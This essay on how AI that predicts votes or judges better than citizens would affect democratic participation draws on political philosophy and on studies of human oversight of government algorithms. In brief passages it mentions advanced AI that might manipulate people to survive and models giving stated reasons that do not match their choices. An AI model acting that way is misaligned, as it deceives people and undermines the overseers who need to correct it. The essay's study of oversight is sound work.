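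Those answers can also be read more charitably. Someone who says that Jill could have voted differently may mean only that nothing was stopping her and that she would have done so if she had wanted to, which is compatible with perfect prediction. The questions do not clearly distinguish this reading from the less charitable one, so it remains uncertain how people would react if they really believed that a machine could foresee everything they did.

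Readers were also judging a stranger's freedom, and people might feel differently about a forecast of their own vote. But the story separates predictability from replacement, because Jill goes to the polls and her ballot counts. If officials had sent her home and counted the scan instead, her preference would have been just as much her own, but she would not have voted.

Being predictable might also discourage people indirectly, by persuading them that they have no free will. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who read a passage denying free will cheated more on an arithmetic test than students who read something else. But in a replication that other psychologists published in 2020, with more than 600 participants, the passage had no detectable effect on cheating or even on belief in free will. These experiments also measured cheating rather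 than voting, so they give little reason to expect that predictable citizens would stop voting.

### Who wants a machine to decide

People may also welcome being replaced. In IE University's 2021 survey, about half of Europeans supported giving some politicians' seats to AI, but this was before ChatGPT, when few respondents would have discussed politics with a machine. The Collective Intelligence Project has more recent figures from Global Dialogues, its series of international surveys. In the ninth round, 36.6% of 1,103 participants across 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

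CIP's figures are not entirely consistent. Agnew, its research director, also gives about 37%, for a comparison with government representatives, but *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, gives 58% for a comparison with local elected representatives. People may think less of their local politicians, but a gap of 21 points seems large for such a small change of wording. The review may have attached the 58% to the wrong question, because CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Trusting a chatbot more than a politician is in any case a weaker commitment than wanting it to decide.

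Respondents were comparing AI with politicians, and many of them think badly of politicians. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on about 4,000 participants, found low trust in traditional institutions alongside high confidence in chatbots. Someone who thinks a chatbot would do better than the mayor may mostly be expressing a low opinion of the mayor. Support was lower when the question was about power rather than competence. According to the 2025 review, 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

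None of these questions asked people whether they would give up their own vote. A citizen can want a machine to replace her representative and still want to choose the machine or vote it out. In the ninth round, participants strongly preferred help from AI to help from humans in understanding issues and making their own informed choices, which suggests that many of them still want to do the choosing.

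Few voters chose an AI politician when they had the option. Gudiño-Rosero lists several attempts to create one, including SAM in New Zealand, Leader Lars in Denmark and AI Mayor in Japan, and notes that they attracted more media attention than electoral support. AI Mayor received 516 votes in a 2022 election. These projects were partly publicity stunts and predate the best current models, so a serious candidate might do better today. But survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and on this evidence they are a poor guide to how people would vote.

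### Having a say without saying anything

Political efficacy is the sense that one's political action can matter. Political scientists usually divide it into internal efficacy, a person's confidence that she can understand and take part in politics, and external efficacy, her belief that the government responds to people like her. Accurate prediction would not necessarily reduce either. A government that knew what its citizens wanted might respond to them better than one that had to guess between elections, which could raise their external efficacy.

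American election surveys have long measured external efficacy, the belief that government responds to citizens, by asking whether people agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". A citizen whose twin votes accurately for her would find this hard to answer, because the government counts her opinions but nothing she does has any effect. If she disagrees with the statement, the survey will record high external efficacy, even though she may have no reason to vote herself.

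The evidence so far suggests that being replaceable discourages people more than being predictable. About one in nine French overseas voters stayed at home because they knew their votes could not matter, whereas most readers of Jill's story did not think that a correct prediction made her vote any less her own. But this compares what people did in real elections with what others said about a fictional woman. Researchers could test the difference directly by telling some voters that a model had forecast their choice and sealed the forecast, and telling others that the model would vote for them if they stayed at home. If turnout fell only in the second group, forecasting citizens' choices would threaten participation much less than acting on the forecasts without them.

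## Which reasons for participation survive

Citizens who stay at home because a machine could vote for them may be making a mistake, depending on why participation is valuable. Philosophers have given several reasons. To test them, suppose both assumptions hold in full. A machine can predict how every citizen would vote on any question, and keeps its forecasts secret so that nobody can make them wrong by reacting to them. It also judges what is just, or best for everyone, better than any citizen does. A town with this machine could count the predicted votes, so that residents' own views still settled each question, or let the machine decide by its own judgment, as Lechterman's algocrat does. A reason for participation survives if it still gives residents grounds to take part themselves.

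### Better decisions

Many people defend democracy by its results. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (Lovett and Zuehl, 2022) lists some of the usual claims: democracies may prevent famines, promote peace, generate growth and respect rights more reliably than other regimes. Instrumentalists think such results are democracy's whole justification. Lechterman argues that, to be consistent, they would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to an AI ruler, or algocrat, if engineers overcame the technology's problems. Today's AI is biased and open to hacking, and more advanced systems might manipulate people to survive.

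One reply appeals to the number of citizens. The Condorcet jury theorem applies to votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. When 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. A large electorate of mediocre judges could therefore be right more often than a machine with 95% accuracy.

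If prediction is complete, this doesn't give anyone a reason to vote in person, because the predicted votes would produce the same majority as the real ones. And if the machine judges better than the electorate as a whole, the town would do better to follow the machine. The theorem matters more while prediction is imperfect. If 10,001 digital twins run on one model and share its mistakes, their majority may be hardly more reliable than a single twin. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that AI proxies would have the cognitive diversity of the people they represent. They add that political argument brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that people active in public life sometimes propose things nobody had thought of wanting.

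An instrumentalist still has one good reason to keep citizens involved, which is to catch the machine's failures. Lechterman's obligation begins only when engineers have solved the problems he lists, and citizens would need a way to know whether those problems had been solved. A machine that judges well today might also judge badly after an update or a hack. Suppose 98 of its next 100 decisions each leave the town one unit better off than the residents' own choice would have, and the other two each leave it 100 units worse off. The town loses 102 units overall. If residents can reverse the two bad decisions when only a tenth of the damage has been done, the town gains 78 units. So someone who cares only about results might let the machine make most decisions and still want residents to be able to overrule it.

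Democracy also helps people to accept decisions they dislike, which Lazar and Manuali call conciliation. Anyone can understand a majority vote, and a resident who wanted a library and saw most of her neighbours vote for a clinic knows why she lost. If a machine chooses the clinic, she has to trust that the choice was right. A very good algocrat would take this into account, and might order a vote because it predicted that voting would calm the losers. But calming them would be its only reason for holding the vote, and a convincing imitation of a vote might calm them just as well.

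### Rule that people can follow

Philosophers argued about rule by the wise long before computers. The American philosopher David Estlund calls it epistocracy and treats it as a serious challenge to democracy. In *The threat of algocracy*, the Irish philosopher John Danaher (2016) based an argument about algorithms on Estlund's. In Danaher's account, the case for epistocracy is that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and some people are better at recognising which these are, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund rejects this conclusion because he thinks a government that coerces people must be able to justify its procedures in terms they can understand and accept, and experts who know more than they can explain cannot do this.

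Danaher thinks that algorithms are even more likely to fail it. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the humans in the system can do, even if humans still sign the decisions. This is milder than rule by Lechterman's algocrat. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose of the system, and it does reduce waste, but they cannot find anything without the software. A parliament that relied on algorithms to the same degree might know what its laws were for without knowing why they took the form they did.

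A machine that gave reasons might not solve this problem. Danaher would want a taxpayer to be able to examine the factors that led to her audit, not just hear that the system is good at finding tax evaders. He wrote before language models could discuss their conclusions at length. A current model could answer her questions, but its explanation might not describe what actually produced the decision. Kasat and colleagues found that some models gave high-minded reasons that did not match their choices.

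But people can learn a good deal about a system without seeing inside it. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, point out that ride-hailing drivers have found ways to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing its algorithm, and that publishing code doesn't help people who can't read it. They conclude that technical transparency is different from political understanding. Still, those drivers can only exploit the pricing rule, not change it, and contestability requires a way to change a rule as well as an understanding of what is wrong with it.

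Danaher does not want to dismantle such systems. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be fairer. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argued that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about it may come from a majority that prefers officials biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build in their own biases. But he thinks societies will have to weigh the loss of participation and comprehension against gains in effectiveness and fairness, and he is pessimistic about keeping all four.

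### Who stands above whom

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, defends democracy on grounds of social equality. He denies that it is valuable because it gives people what they want, makes them self-governing or offers them worthwhile civic activities. He argues that unequal political power creates an objectionable hierarchy, something like a hereditary caste. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects similarly to hierarchies of command. On either view, a king's subjects are his inferiors even if he governs superbly.

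This complaint is harder to make about a machine. Lechterman points out that the algocrat is not a person, does not live among its subjects and does not collect privileges from them. No citizen has to obey another, because all are equally powerless. Predicted votes look better still, since each citizen's forecast counts once. Lovett and Zuehl take this as a sign that equality cannot be all that makes democracy valuable, because otherwise abolishing everyone's political power would be as good as sharing it.

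But somebody has to build, own and repair the machine, and decide when to update it. If an engineer can change how much weight the town's machine gives to the sick compared with the young, she has more power over the clinic than any resident, even if she never uses it. Danaher accepts that the threat of algocracy then becomes a threat of epistocracy, but adds that such systems may outgrow their designers' understanding.

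In *Replies*, a response to his critics, Kolodny considers impersonal frameworks that give some people more power or authority than others. He thinks the people with less still have a complaint against inferiority, and mentions two remedies. A society can give everyone equal influence over the framework, or change the framework so that it no longer gives anyone greater power. In the town's case, equal influence would mean that the residents jointly control the machine, which is a form of participation. The alternative is a machine that nobody can alter, including its builders. No resident would then be above another, but nobody could correct the machine. A town that handed over its decisions could therefore have equality without participation only by giving up contestability.

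Equality might not be worth much if participation did no good. According to Lazar and Manuali, Anderson holds that democracy has value apart from its results only if it also produces good results. If so, holding useless votes merely as a mark of equal respect would be pointless. Joint control over the machine is easier to defend, because it also protects residents against the engineer.

### Foreseeing a promise and making one

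Lovett and Zuehl think that democracy has a further value, which is that it gives citizens authorship of their political affairs. In their example, a reliable deity devises an algorithm that takes a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If a country replaced its legislature with this algorithm, nobody would have power over anybody else, and plausibly nobody would suffer coercion from the lawmaker, since an algorithm is not an agent. Yet the country seems to lose something, which Lovett and Zuehl explain as the loss of its citizens' authorship.

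Lovett and Zuehl hold that people author their lives to the extent that they bring about important parts of them and those parts express their intentions. Liking the result is not enough. A woman who got her husband in a lottery might be happy with him, and he might be exactly the man she would have picked, but she did not choose him. No citizen can be the sole author of a country's laws, but citizens can be joint authors if the laws express intentions they share. Lechterman describes the loss of authorship as alienation, in which people might live in a world that served their interests and still be unable to see it as their own.

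Predicted votes are a harder case than the deity's algorithm, because the laws would still depend on the citizens. If enough residents came to prefer a library, the forecasts would change and the town would build one. The residents' preferences would therefore cause the result, which is part of what authorship requires, but the residents would not have acted on those preferences.

Correctly predicting that someone would make a promise does not create the obligation that the promise itself would. Suppose that Anna is going abroad for a year and knows Ben so well that she is certain he would promise to look after her dog if she asked. If she leaves without asking, he has no promise to keep, even though her forecast was correct. If she does ask, he promises, as she foresaw, and is then obliged to look after the dog. The promise is still his own and still binding, even though she was certain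 he would make it.

A predicted choice can therefore still be a person's own, provided that she makes it. Most readers of Jill's story judged that her vote was still her own. If she never makes the choice, nobody can hold her to a forecast of it. This matters most where voting resembles promising. When residents vote to pay for one another's care, or authorise a mayor to act in their name, they take on commitments and share responsibility for what follows. Other votes are more like ordering lunch, where a regular customer may be pleased if the waiter brings her usual soup before she orders. A town could probably rely on a prediction in the same way to choose the colour of its park benches.

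When a patient is unconscious, doctors may have to act on their best guess about what she would want. Once she is awake and able to decide, they must ask her, even if they have guessed correctly for years, because a guess can stand in for her consent only when she cannot give it. Similarly, a government that used predicted votes would be substituting guesses for the consent of citizens who are able to give it.

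Many voters may have little authorship to lose. Lovett (2020) argues that if citizens are as ignorant, irrational and easily influenced as many political scientists believe, they don't achieve this kind of autonomy when they vote. The value of authorship is also unclear. Lovett and Zuehl admit that a very unjust society would have strong reasons to adopt the deity's algorithm, and Lechterman suspects that many people would trade authorship for a large reduction in injustice. A sick person in a town without a clinic may reasonably care more about getting one than about who decided to build it. Authorship therefore remains a reason to take part under both assumptions, but other reasons can outweigh it.

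Citizens might try to keep their authorship by voting once to install the machine. They would have made that decision themselves, but their grandchildren would not have. Lovett and Zuehl compare the deity's algorithm to the "dead hand of the past", a complaint about entrenched constitutions often associated with Thomas Jefferson. Later generations would need their own chance to keep or remove the machine.

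### Practice that counts

The formation view is that participation is valuable because it makes people capable citizens, whatever decisions it produces. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Politics Cannot be Simulated* contrasts this with aggregation, which treats citizens as sources of preferences for the government to collect. Its main example is ancient Athens, where the assembly met about forty times a year and a lottery filled the Council of Five Hundred, so most male citizens spent a year helping to run the state. A few professional administrators would have been much quicker. According to the essay, the Athenians accepted the delay because the point of the system was to produce citizens.

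The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar argument about juries in the 1830s. He thought that juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but that serving on one taught a man "not to recoil before the responsibility of his own actions". The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that even occasional public duties made a private citizen "weigh interests not his own". Neither argument depends on ordinary people being the best judges, so both still hold if machines judge better. They also hold if machines can predict a jury's verdict, because the prediction doesn't teach jurors what they would have learned by reaching the verdict themselves.

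It is less clear that practice would still form citizens if its results did not count. Suppose a court keeps its juries but lets a machine decide every case, and the jurors know this. They could still learn to weigh evidence and listen to each other, as law students do in mock trials. They would not learn the responsibility Tocqueville had in mind, because their verdicts would not send anyone to prison. Cosmos Institute holds that formation consists in sharing responsibility for consequences with other citizens, so no AI system can supply it. That is probably too strong for skills such as listening, but it is right about responsibility. Even law students presumably take mock trials seriously partly because they expect to try real cases later.

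If the results do count, however, the mistakes jurors make while learning harm other people. Suppose that juries convict an innocent person in 20 trials out of 1,000 and the machine does so in one. A country with 1,000 trials a year would convict 19 more innocent people so that 12,000 jurors could learn to be responsible, and few of those 19 would think this fair. It is easier to justify letting residents manage a park or part of a school's budget, where mistakes do less harm and mostly affect the people who make them. Tocqueville himself believed that people learned to govern themselves in large matters by starting with small ones.

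But if a machine makes the major decisions, it is unclear what residents are practising for. Some philosophers would answer that taking part in politics is part of a good life, though Kolodny does not rest democracy on this claim, and people who dislike meetings may not accept it. A more persuasive answer is that somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong. Residents who have never had to choose between a clinic and a library will find it hard to tell whether the machine has chosen badly. Formation therefore supports the instrumental case for keeping citizens able to overrule the machine.

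The evidence that participation improves people is weaker than the argument for it. Cosmos Institute cites no measurements, and concedes that few people today would say their political system sharpens their capacity for self-government. Athens had more practice at political participation than any modern country, though only about a tenth of its residents were full citizens with the right to take part. Its assembly still voted to kill the people of Mytilene, a city that had revolted. It reversed the order the next day after a second debate, which at least shows the value of being able to undo a decision.

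### Beginning something new

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) valued politics as a place where people could start things. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) contrasts three of her ideas with decisions made by algorithms. Plurality means that people meet as equals but are all different. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new, which Arendt connected with birth, because each birth brings a new person into the world. Judgment is the ability to assess a particular case by imagining how it looks to others. In what the article calls "Arendtian practices", people exchange opinions as equals and decide together, which sometimes leads to something new.

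Complete prediction does not refute natality, because an event can be new even if a machine predicted it. Suppose a town closes its library, and a group of residents move back in and run it themselves, on the very day a machine had forecast. The forecast made this unsurprising to observers, but the town now has a library run by its readers, which it never had before, and it has one because they acted.

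Arendt sometimes claimed more than this. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, explains that for Arendt, action interrupts chains of causes and begins a new one. If complete prediction is possible because earlier causes fix what people do, nobody ever acts in that sense, and her stronger claim is false. Her weaker claim survives, because people can still bring about together something that did not exist before.

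In practice, prediction threatens new beginnings mainly by allowing others to prevent them. A council that knew about the occupation months ahead could change the locks or offer the organisers jobs. That would stop the residents without showing that they were incapable of starting anything, and some of them might never find out that the council had intervened.

Another question is whether a machine could itself begin something new, which Arendt considered essential to political action. Ohly argues that AI cannot act politically in her sense. His strongest argument is that a language model takes on a different profile for each user, so it is not one individual among others who can recognise them as free and be recognised as free by them. His other two arguments are less convincing. He notes that ChatGPT tends to summarise opposing views without endorsing one, but developers can train a model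 to take sides. He also notes that everything ChatGPT writes is an effect of its program and training data, but if human behaviour is completely predictable, it may be an effect of earlier causes too.

He also draws on Arendt's distinction between who somebody is and what she is. A list of a woman's qualities describes what she is, and other people may share every quality on it. Arendt thought that who she is becomes clear only when she speaks and acts among other people. A council with a perfect digital twin of her would know what she would say, but her neighbours would not have heard her say it, and she would not have heard their replies. She might also want to reply to the twin. Longo and Kudina describe how people who ask ChatGPT to describe them then dispute the description, edit it and test it on others.

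These are reasons to want a public life, but not necessarily to want elections. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* finds Arendtian practices in workplaces, neighbourhood associations and patient groups as well as in politics. If an algocrat governed but left such groups alone, people could still begin things together, though they couldn't change the law. The article replies in effect that the practices and the political system depend on each other, since no society can stay democratic for long unless its citizens have experience of making decisions together.

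### Publics and preferences

A digital twin records one person's preferences, and an aggregation rule combines them with everybody else's. This leaves out how people form political preferences, which they do largely by belonging to groups. The American philosopher John Dewey used the word "public" for people who share a problem, recognise that they share it and organise to deal with it. On this view, a public is a collective actor whose members work out what they want partly by bargaining with one another. Until they have done so, there may be no settled preferences for a machine to collect.

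David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) gives an example. When American doctors and scientists began to revise the rules an algorithm uses to allocate donated kidneys, patients and donors' families joined the argument with different ideas of fairness. Reaching a compromise took ten years, far longer than anyone had expected. Not everyone liked the result, but most participants could accept it.

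A coalition can also hold together when adding up its members' opinions would predict a split. ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota, brings together churches, 46 Muslim centres and community groups, about 500 childcare centres and others. In 2022 it was building support for a package of social legislation when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Progressive Christians in the coalition were outraged, while the Muslim groups and some of the rural members approved. But the members' leaders had been meeting and negotiating for years, and they agreed to stay together. The package passed in 2023, although its supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

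A machine that predicted perfectly could also have simulated the leaders' meetings and forecast that the coalition would hold, and the state could have passed the same laws without anybody meeting. But the simulation could not have committed the real leaders to anything, just as Anna's forecast could not commit Ben. If opponents had tried to repeal the laws a year later, no coalition would have existed to defend the laws.

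Machine judgment is a greater challenge. If an algocrat reliably kept good laws, the coalition would have nothing to defend, and its members might leave for other activities. They would need the coalition again if the algocrat, or whoever controlled it, began to govern badly, because scattered individuals find it hard to resist any ruler. By then it might be too late to rebuild the coalition. Strong associations can also harm democracy. In Germany in the 1920s and early 1930s they helped the Nazis to rise, so the organisations worth preserving are probably those that have to bargain with people unlike their own members.

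### What to leave to citizens

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that use language models to summarise public comments, draft statements that many people can support, stand in for voters and moderate discussions. Drawing on several of the reasons above, they conclude that societies should not automate the parts of democracy that are valuable apart from their results. A citizen cannot exercise civic virtue by delegating politics to a proxy, and she and an opponent cannot change each other's minds if only their proxies meet. Lazar and Manuali would rather use language models in informal public debate, for example to help people find information or understand a language they don't speak well.

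They also want decision procedures to be simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and doubt that language models will ever meet these criteria. This objection is stronger against a model that writes a compromise than against one that predicts votes, because officials could add up predicted votes in the ordinary way, and only the forecast of each person's vote would be obscure. A government could let citizens check and correct their own forecasts before the count, but doing so carefully would amount to voting.

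Their advice does not settle what to do when automating something would greatly benefit other people, such as the 19 wrongly convicted defendants. A reason for citizens to decide something themselves can hold under both assumptions and still be outweighed by a stronger reason. The table therefore shows only whether each reason still holds and what institutions would have to provide for people to act on it.

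| Reason to take part | If prediction is complete | If machines judge better | What it requires of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Fails, since predicted votes give the same result | Survives only as a check on the machine | Power to overrule or replace the machine |
| Acceptance by losers | Survives if losers distrust the forecasts | Survives unless losers trust the machine | A count that anyone can verify |
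| Comprehension | Survives | Survives, even if the machine gives reasons | Reasons that people can examine and challenge |
| Social equality | Survives if anyone can alter the model | Survives if anyone can alter the machine | Equal control over those who build and own it |
| Authorship | Survives, because a forecast is not a choice | Survives, but better results may outweigh it | Decisions that citizens actually make |
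| Formation | Survives | Survives where mistakes are tolerable | Real responsibility for results |
| Beginning something new | Survives, apart from the surprise | Survives, though not only in politics | Freedom to organise without pre-emption |
| Collective publics | Survives, because simulated commitments bind nobody | Weaker, but needed to resist bad rule | Lasting groups with something to bargain over |

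## Participation kept up for show

Most of the reasons for taking part that still hold under both assumptions require institutions to let citizens make real decisions. A government with a better judge than its citizens might prefer not to do that, but still want them to feel involved, since people who feel involved are usually more willing to accept decisions they dislike. It could keep the elections, public consultations and officials' signatures while letting machines decide everything these once decided. Norman Muller, who goes home proud in Asimov's "Franchise", lives under such a government.

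Public participation could become a show without anyone planning it. A mayor might follow a model's advice because it has been right before, and keep holding public hearings because the law requires them. After twenty years, the hearings might no longer affect any decisions.

### Elections that change nothing

The crudest way to make an election meaningless is fraud, in which officials ignore the ballots and announce a winner that the machine has picked. But an election can also lose most of its effect when the count is honest. Suppose two parties compete for a town council, and both would consult the same model once in office. Councillors have to explain themselves when things go wrong only if they rejected its advice, so each party would follow it on 97 of every 100 decisions. The ballots determine who sits on the council, but they can change at most six of those 100 decisions, even if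 the parties would reject the advice on different ones.

Officials could also decide an election by predicted votes and burn the ballots unread. If the predictions were perfect, the announced totals would match those of an honest count. Citizens could not tell from the results, even over many elections, whether anyone had counted their ballots. To find out, they would have to examine the rules and the people in charge of the count.

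### Consultations with known answers

American federal agencies normally must publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones before the regulation becomes final. If a model could predict the comments, the agency would learn nothing by inviting them, but the people who wrote in might still expect somebody to read their comments.

Agencies have begun to use language models for parts of this procedure. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. The presenter at a staff demonstration reportedly claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee concluded that the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that he wanted rules that were "good enough".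 The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Another official predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Some of this may be salesmanship, since two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way.

Agencies are also developing tools to sort the comments they receive. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that this work is hard to check. A lawyer can easily confirm that a model has understood one court case, but staff may have to read thousands of comments to confirm that it has summarised them fairly, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Ascher suggests testing the tools on past consultations that the agency has already analysed, and comparing new summaries with a sample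 of comments that staff think important. Even with these precautions, he warns, officials may rubber-stamp the model's output.

Models may also influence the comments themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and its suggestions shifted both the opinions they expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. So one model could draft a regulation, other models could shape the comments on it, and a model could write the final summary, even though every document carried a person's name.

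Even then, the American procedure would be more than a show. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to significant comments, which gives commenters some power over officials who don't want to hear from them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If it does, commenters' power may grow.

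### Officials who cannot check what they sign

Governments usually respond to fears of rule by machine by promising that a human will approve each decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that make some version of this promise. Some restrict decisions software makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others stress that officials must be free to override the software, or require their review to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law on facial recognition does.

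An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Being free to override an algorithm helps only if officials can tell when to override it, and most of the research Green examined suggests they cannot do so reliably. A legal requirement that oversight be "meaningful" does not give them this ability. He concludes that human oversight policies can do harm, because they create "a false sense of security" about flawed algorithms and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

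Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Heavy workloads make the problem worse. An official who has to approve 200 benefit decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review under such pressure "degrades into rubber-stamping". Reviewers also depend on the person or system that selects their cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tested a procedure for sending some of a model's outputs to humans, points out that even competent reviewers can't correct errors that never reach them.

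Reviewers can also disagree with a machine often and still provide little protection. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendation in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased, so they were no more likely to reject advice from the biased one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published the findings, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination.

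Reviewers like that could make matters worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. An official who approves everything leaves those 50 errors in place. One who reverses 100 decisions at random will, on average, correct five errors and create 95 new ones, leaving 140. She has real power over the people concerned but does not protect them.

The evidence from courts is more encouraging. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of an American risk score for defendants awaiting trial, which judges followed 70% of the time, and cites other studies in which judges often overrode the software. In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. So human control can be real when the human knows something useful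 that the machine does not. If machines came to know more and judge better than any official, that advantage would disappear. It is also unclear how far these results apply to everyday work, because most experiments on oversight have used artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

A formal approval with no real decision behind it can still be useful to people in power. Kierse (2025), in *Democracy in the Age of AI*, argues that automation lets managers deny responsibility, because an applicant who is refused a benefit finds nobody to confront. He compares citizens to Americans who save for retirement through large funds. The savers own the shares, but the fund managers vote them, and few savers object because the arrangement is convenient and generally works. The comparison makes automated government look a little better than Kierse intends, because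 savers who distrust a fund can usually switch to another more easily than citizens can move to another state.

### Masters, monarchs and ladders

Tocqueville worried about something similar in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined a mild government that looked after its citizens so thoroughly that they stopped doing anything for themselves. In a passage that Cosmos Institute quotes, he wrote that such a power "does not tyrannize, but it compresses, enervates, extinguishes, and stupefies a people". He did not think elections would cure this, because citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose their master and then return to it, consoled that they had picked their own guardian. He also doubted that people who had lost the habit of running their own affairs would choose well.

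Tocqueville's citizens at least make a real choice. If the machine governs no matter who wins, even that brief moment of independence has no effect. But his argument that they would choose badly matters less if the machine governs well whatever they choose.

The English journalist Walter Bagehot thought some ceremony was useful in government. In *The English Constitution* (1867) he distinguished the "dignified" parts of a constitution, which win people's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria was the main dignified part and the cabinet the main efficient one. He wrote that the monarch kept only the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. If a machine governed, the electorate could end up in the queen's position, honoured in ceremonies and consulted by ministers but without the power to decide.

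As British monarchs lost power, it passed to ministers whom Parliament could dismiss and, eventually, to politicians whom most adults could vote out. But if citizens' role becomes ceremonial, as the monarch's did, power passes to a machine or to the people who control it, and there may be nobody left who can dismiss them.

Bagehot thought the disguise useful, but the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein considered participation for show an insult. She had worked for the federal government on citizen participation in poor city neighbourhoods, and in 1969 she published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". Its eight rungs, from the bottom up, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She called the lowest two non-participation and the next three tokenism. Citizens have some real power only on the top three.

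Her example of therapy is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to a local agency, which offered him child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital. She criticised consultation because people who answered one survey after another had merely "participated in participation", while officials gained proof that they had gone through the motions.

A government that used digital twins to learn exactly what poor residents wanted, and then provided it, would remove one of Arnstein's main grievances, that empty participation left the powerless with nothing. But the residents would be no higher up the ladder. If the government stopped providing what they wanted, they would have no more means of insisting on it than the father had.

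### Speaking after the decision

Psychologists have studied whether people value a chance to speak, which they call "voice", when it cannot change anything. The most relevant experiment is in "Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice" (1990), by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all.

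The students who spoke beforehand gave the highest ratings for fairness, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Being heard therefore made the procedure seem fairer even when the students had no chance to influence the target, and having that chance made it seem fairer still.

This is the best evidence that participation that has no effect can satisfy people, but it supports an honest version better than a deceptive one, because the students who spoke afterwards knew that the target was already fixed. A government that staged a fake consultation would be seeking the higher ratings that came from students who spoke beforehand, while giving people no more influence than those who spoke afterwards. The stakes were also low, and few students can have thought they had a right to set the target, whereas citizens may well think they have a right to choose their government.

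People may not need to speak to consider a procedure fair, as long as they have the chance. *Action or opportunity* describes a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while speaking did not. A cynical government could exploit this by opening a website for comments and hoping that few people use it. The students were also more likely to speak if they thought it would achieve something, so few people would probably use a channel they knew to be useless.

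Giving people a say can also backfire. In the late 1970s the American psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that a chance to speak often made people more content with a disappointing result. But sometimes, for example when they learned that others also thought the result unfair, people who had spoken were less satisfied than those who had never had a say, apparently because they suspected that the procedure was a sham. Folger called this the frustration effect.

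The two findings are compatible because Lind and his colleagues gave students no particular reason to feel cheated, while Folger's participants had evidence that something was wrong. Citizens are more often in the position of Folger's participants, since they can compare grievances in conversation, in newspapers and at elections. One rigged consultation might calm them, but a long series that always reached the government's preferred answer probably would not.

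A government can make its decisions seem fair more honestly by explaining them. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that people's judgments of fairness also depend on whether the decision-maker justifies the decision, regardless of what chance they had to speak. An algocrat could give its reasons without pretending that anyone had helped it decide.

### What the ritual might be good for

Someone could defend the illusion of participation by comparing it to a parent letting a three-year-old stir the cake mixture. The parent would bake the same cake without help, but the child is happy and proud, and nobody is worse off. If machines governed better than people, citizens might likewise get both better decisions and the satisfaction of voting. Exposing the pretence would take away that satisfaction without improving the laws.

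The comparison also suggests a second defence, because the child is learning to cook. Voting, attending hearings and reading about policy might maintain citizens' political skills in case they need them again. These activities might also preserve institutions that would be hard to rebuild in an emergency. If the machine failed, a country with polling stations, electoral registers and a parliament that met every week would surely recover faster than one that had abolished them.

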